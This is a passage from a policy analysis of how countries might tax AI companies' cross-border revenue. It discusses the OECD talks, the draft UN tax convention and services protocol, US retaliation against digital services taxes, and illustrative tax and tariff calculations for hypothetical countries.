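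Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that by the end of October the Inclusive Framework's members had asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. This is a modest result after ten months, and it does not settle whether the rules need to change. Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, calls the prospect of success unclear but welcomes the talks "given the alternatives".

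Slow talks suit the United States, because American companies' profit stays where it is while the talks continue. Market countries also have a reason to keep negotiating, because a government in talks at the OECD can tell its parliament that a digital services tax is temporary and tell Washington that it would prefer an agreement.

### The UN convention

Countries that wanted faster change took the question to the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority. UN members are negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation and two protocols, one on cross-border services. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Negotiators published the first full drafts in July 2026, discussed them in New York in August, and met again in Nairobi from 30 November. They aim to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to EY's *UN releases draft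 Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026).

Article 5 of the draft convention comes closer than any other treaty text to supporting the claims of countries that supply data and users. Under it, a fair division of taxing rights should reflect the real economic contribution of each country, including those where "users or data are located", whether or not the company is physically present there. The quoted words could support Populous if data is located where people produce it, or Host if it is located where servers store it. The list does not include computing power.

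The article sets a general aim and gives no country a right to tax. Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) describes how governments disagreed in August. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the article to mention only economic activity and value creation. Kenya replied that this approach had produced the existing unfair division. Britain accepted a case for giving market countries more of the largest companies' profit, but not a general right based on markets. An earlier draft would have obliged countries to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with the article. The July draft dropped this obligation, and the African Group, which represents 54 countries, said the remaining text was no longer a commitment.

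A later part of the July draft would require a country to negotiate in good faith if another member asks it to bring an old treaty into line with the convention. This would not help a country whose main concern is its treaty with the United States, because the United States would not be a member.

### The services protocol

The July draft of the protocol on services would let a country tax payments for foreign services even if the seller has no office there. It has separate rules for automated digital services, defined as services supplied over the internet or another network with minimal human involvement. The examples include search engines, social media, cloud computing and online advertising, but not AI. In August the African Group, with Russia's support, asked negotiators to add AI services. The group also asked them to change the definition to "no or minimal" involvement so that it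 clearly covered autonomous AI. A chatbot subscription probably fits the July wording anyway because the list of examples is open-ended, so naming AI would mainly prevent lawsuits over whether it is covered.

Under the draft, the right to tax a digital service depends on where the consumer lives, where the end users are and where the user data comes from. The last test could help Populous, but the protocol taxes payments, so a free user's conversations give Populous nothing to tax unless someone, such as an advertiser, pays for a service connected with them. The tests can also point to different countries. If a firm in Market pays for a model and builds it into an app used in Populous, both countries might claim the right to tax the payment. Norway and Switzerland warned in August that the order of the tests might not prevent such competing claims.

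The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. Latif, who has proposed that countries tax AI profit where the data came from, suggests a ceiling of 5% for automated digital services in a *Submission Related to Workstream 1* (Latif, 2026). A company could instead choose to pay tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit, taking into account the country's share of its revenue. The table shows how this choice would affect Market, assuming a 5% ceiling, a 25% profit tax and profit divided strictly in proportion to revenue. The last row uses the narrower formula in Article 12B of the UN's model treaty, which sets taxable profit at 30% of local revenue multiplied by the company's profit margin.

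| Tax that Market could collect ($bn) | No profit | $20bn profit | $60bn profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of payments | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 25% of allocated profit | 0 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Whichever the company prefers | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 25% of profit under Article 12B | 0 | 0.68 | 2.03 |

A company that could choose between a tax on profit and a tax on revenue would pay on its profit in bad years and on its revenue in very good ones. The market country would collect nothing from a lab that made a loss, which answers one of the main objections to revenue taxes. But it would also miss most of the gain if AI became as profitable as chips are now.

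The choice also creates a way round the tax. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), from the tax and development research centre ICTD, points out that the draft counts the profit of the company that supplies the service, not of its whole group. OpenAI's Irish company makes very little profit, so if French payments for ChatGPT counted as its income and it chose to pay tax on profit, France would get almost nothing. ICTD adds that a company might put a few employees in a country so that only the profit from their work was taxable there.

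American business opposes the protocol even with this choice. The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026) makes the usual objections to taxing revenue instead of profit. It also cites an Oxford Economics study, commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that found the lost trade and investment would cancel out the revenue. The Council's point about double taxation is stronger, because the draft covers DSTs as well as income taxes and would require the seller's home country to credit them, but American law does not allow a credit for a DST.

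The protocol has also divided the countries still negotiating. Britain, France, Italy and Japan, among others, object to taxing payments instead of profit. European countries want each government to choose which of its existing treaties the protocol would change, and some of their delegates sat out part of a session in August. Decisions can pass by majority if consensus fails, but a majority cannot make any country sign. According to NYU School of Law's *NYU Project Hub on the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, negotiators issued revised drafts of the convention and the other protocol before the Nairobi session, but not of this protocol. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account of the talks, reported that at the end of the first week in Nairobi, Ireland repeated on behalf of all 27 EU countries that protocols should be optional.

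### What retaliation has achieved

American pressure has worked best against taxes that were new or not yet in force.

| Country | Tax | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% DST | Abandoned the day before the first payment, June 2025 |
| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Ended in April 2025, during trade talks |
| New Zealand | Bill for a 3% DST | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Pakistan | 5% tax on foreign online sellers | Lifted in July 2025, during trade talks |
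| Britain | 2% DST | Kept, including in the May 2025 trade deal |
| Austria, France, Italy, Spain | DSTs of 3% to 5% | Kept |
| Turkey | 7.5% DST | Kept, with cuts to 5% and then 2.5% |

Trade talks covered many other subjects, so American pressure may not be the whole reason for each retreat. The European taxes have survived more than six years of threats, and the United States has never collected a tariff it imposed because of a DST. In trade agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia, which had no such tax, promised not to introduce one. Such a promise may matter more for AI than a repeal, because it rules out a tax before there is much revenue to collect.

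Washington had more success opposing the global minimum tax, the other half of the OECD plan. In spring 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries with DSTs or certain minimum tax rules. In June the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from those minimum tax rules, and Congress dropped the provision. The European countries kept their DSTs, which were already raising revenue, but gave up a minimum tax rule that had barely begun to raise any.

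### The arithmetic of a threat

Whether a tax is worth the risk depends heavily on how large the retaliation would be. Suppose Market charges the model company 3% of its sales, collects $1.35bn, and sells Home $60bn of goods a year. Suppose also that a 100% tariff would halve those exports, and that each lost dollar of sales would cost Market 20 cents of income, because its workers and factories would recover the rest by serving other customers. The tariff would then cost Market $6bn a year, so the tax would be worth it only if the chance of retaliation were below about 22%.

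Retaliation on the 2021 model would cost Market far less. A 25% tariff meant to raise $1.35bn would cover $5.4bn of goods. If the tariff cut sales of those goods by an eighth, Market would lose $135m, a tenth of what the tax raises, so it should keep the tax even if the tariff were certain. This may help explain why European countries tolerated the earlier threats.

A 100% tariff would also hurt Home, whose importers and consumers would pay much of it. Home might tolerate the cost of a tariff on one country, but if ten countries like Market acted together, it would have to put the tariff on $600bn of goods or back down.

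Countries differ widely in their exposure to United States trade retaliation. The United States bought about $413bn of goods from Canada in 2024, roughly 400 times what Canada's tax would have raised in a year. It bought about $68bn from Britain, about 55 times what Britain's tax raises. AI makes the trade-off worse for now, because a 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue could raise only $680m a year for all countries outside the United States together, roughly half of what Britain alone collects from its existing DST. A country that extended an old DST to AI subscriptions would gain little, and Washington might treat the change as a new tax.

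### What countries could do without the United States

A group of countries could sign a version of Amount A with a lower ratification threshold, but it would not let most members tax American labs, because their tax treaties with the United States would still require a permanent establishment. A country could cancel its treaty, but its own companies might then pay up to 30% American withholding tax on dividends, interest and royalties from the United States.

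The EU is better placed to use a tax outside the treaties. A common levy would leave the United States facing 27 countries instead of one, and since 2023 the EU has had a law that allows it to respond jointly to economic pressure, including by restricting foreign services. US retaliation could therefore end up hurting the labs. But the United States can also restrict foreign services. In December 2025 the Trade Representative named European service companies that might face fees or restrictions, including the French AI developer Mistral.

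The UN protocol might let countries tax some American AI revenue through treaties that don't include the United States. If France and Ireland both joined and let the protocol change their treaty, France could tax payments to OpenAI's Irish company even if the United States stayed out. OpenAI could respond by having French consumers contract with its American company, as British consumers already do, and the French-American treaty would then apply.

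Countries with few tax treaties have the most legal freedom. ICTD calculates that tax treaties cover 81% of services imports worldwide but only 11% of those by low-income countries. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have no income tax treaty with the United States. In December 2024, Kenya replaced its 1.5% digital services tax with a tax that treats 10% of a foreign digital company's local revenue as profit and taxes that profit at 30%, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The company therefore pays 3% of its local revenue as income tax.

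The UN protocol could be a step backwards for such a country, because it would cap a tax the country can already charge at any rate. In return, the seller's home country would have to credit the tax, which makes local customers less likely to end up paying it. Unless the United States joined, it would owe no such credit, and a country like Populous would have to cap its tax on payments to American labs only if the protocol covered companies from non-member countries. As drafted, it covers only residents of countries that join.
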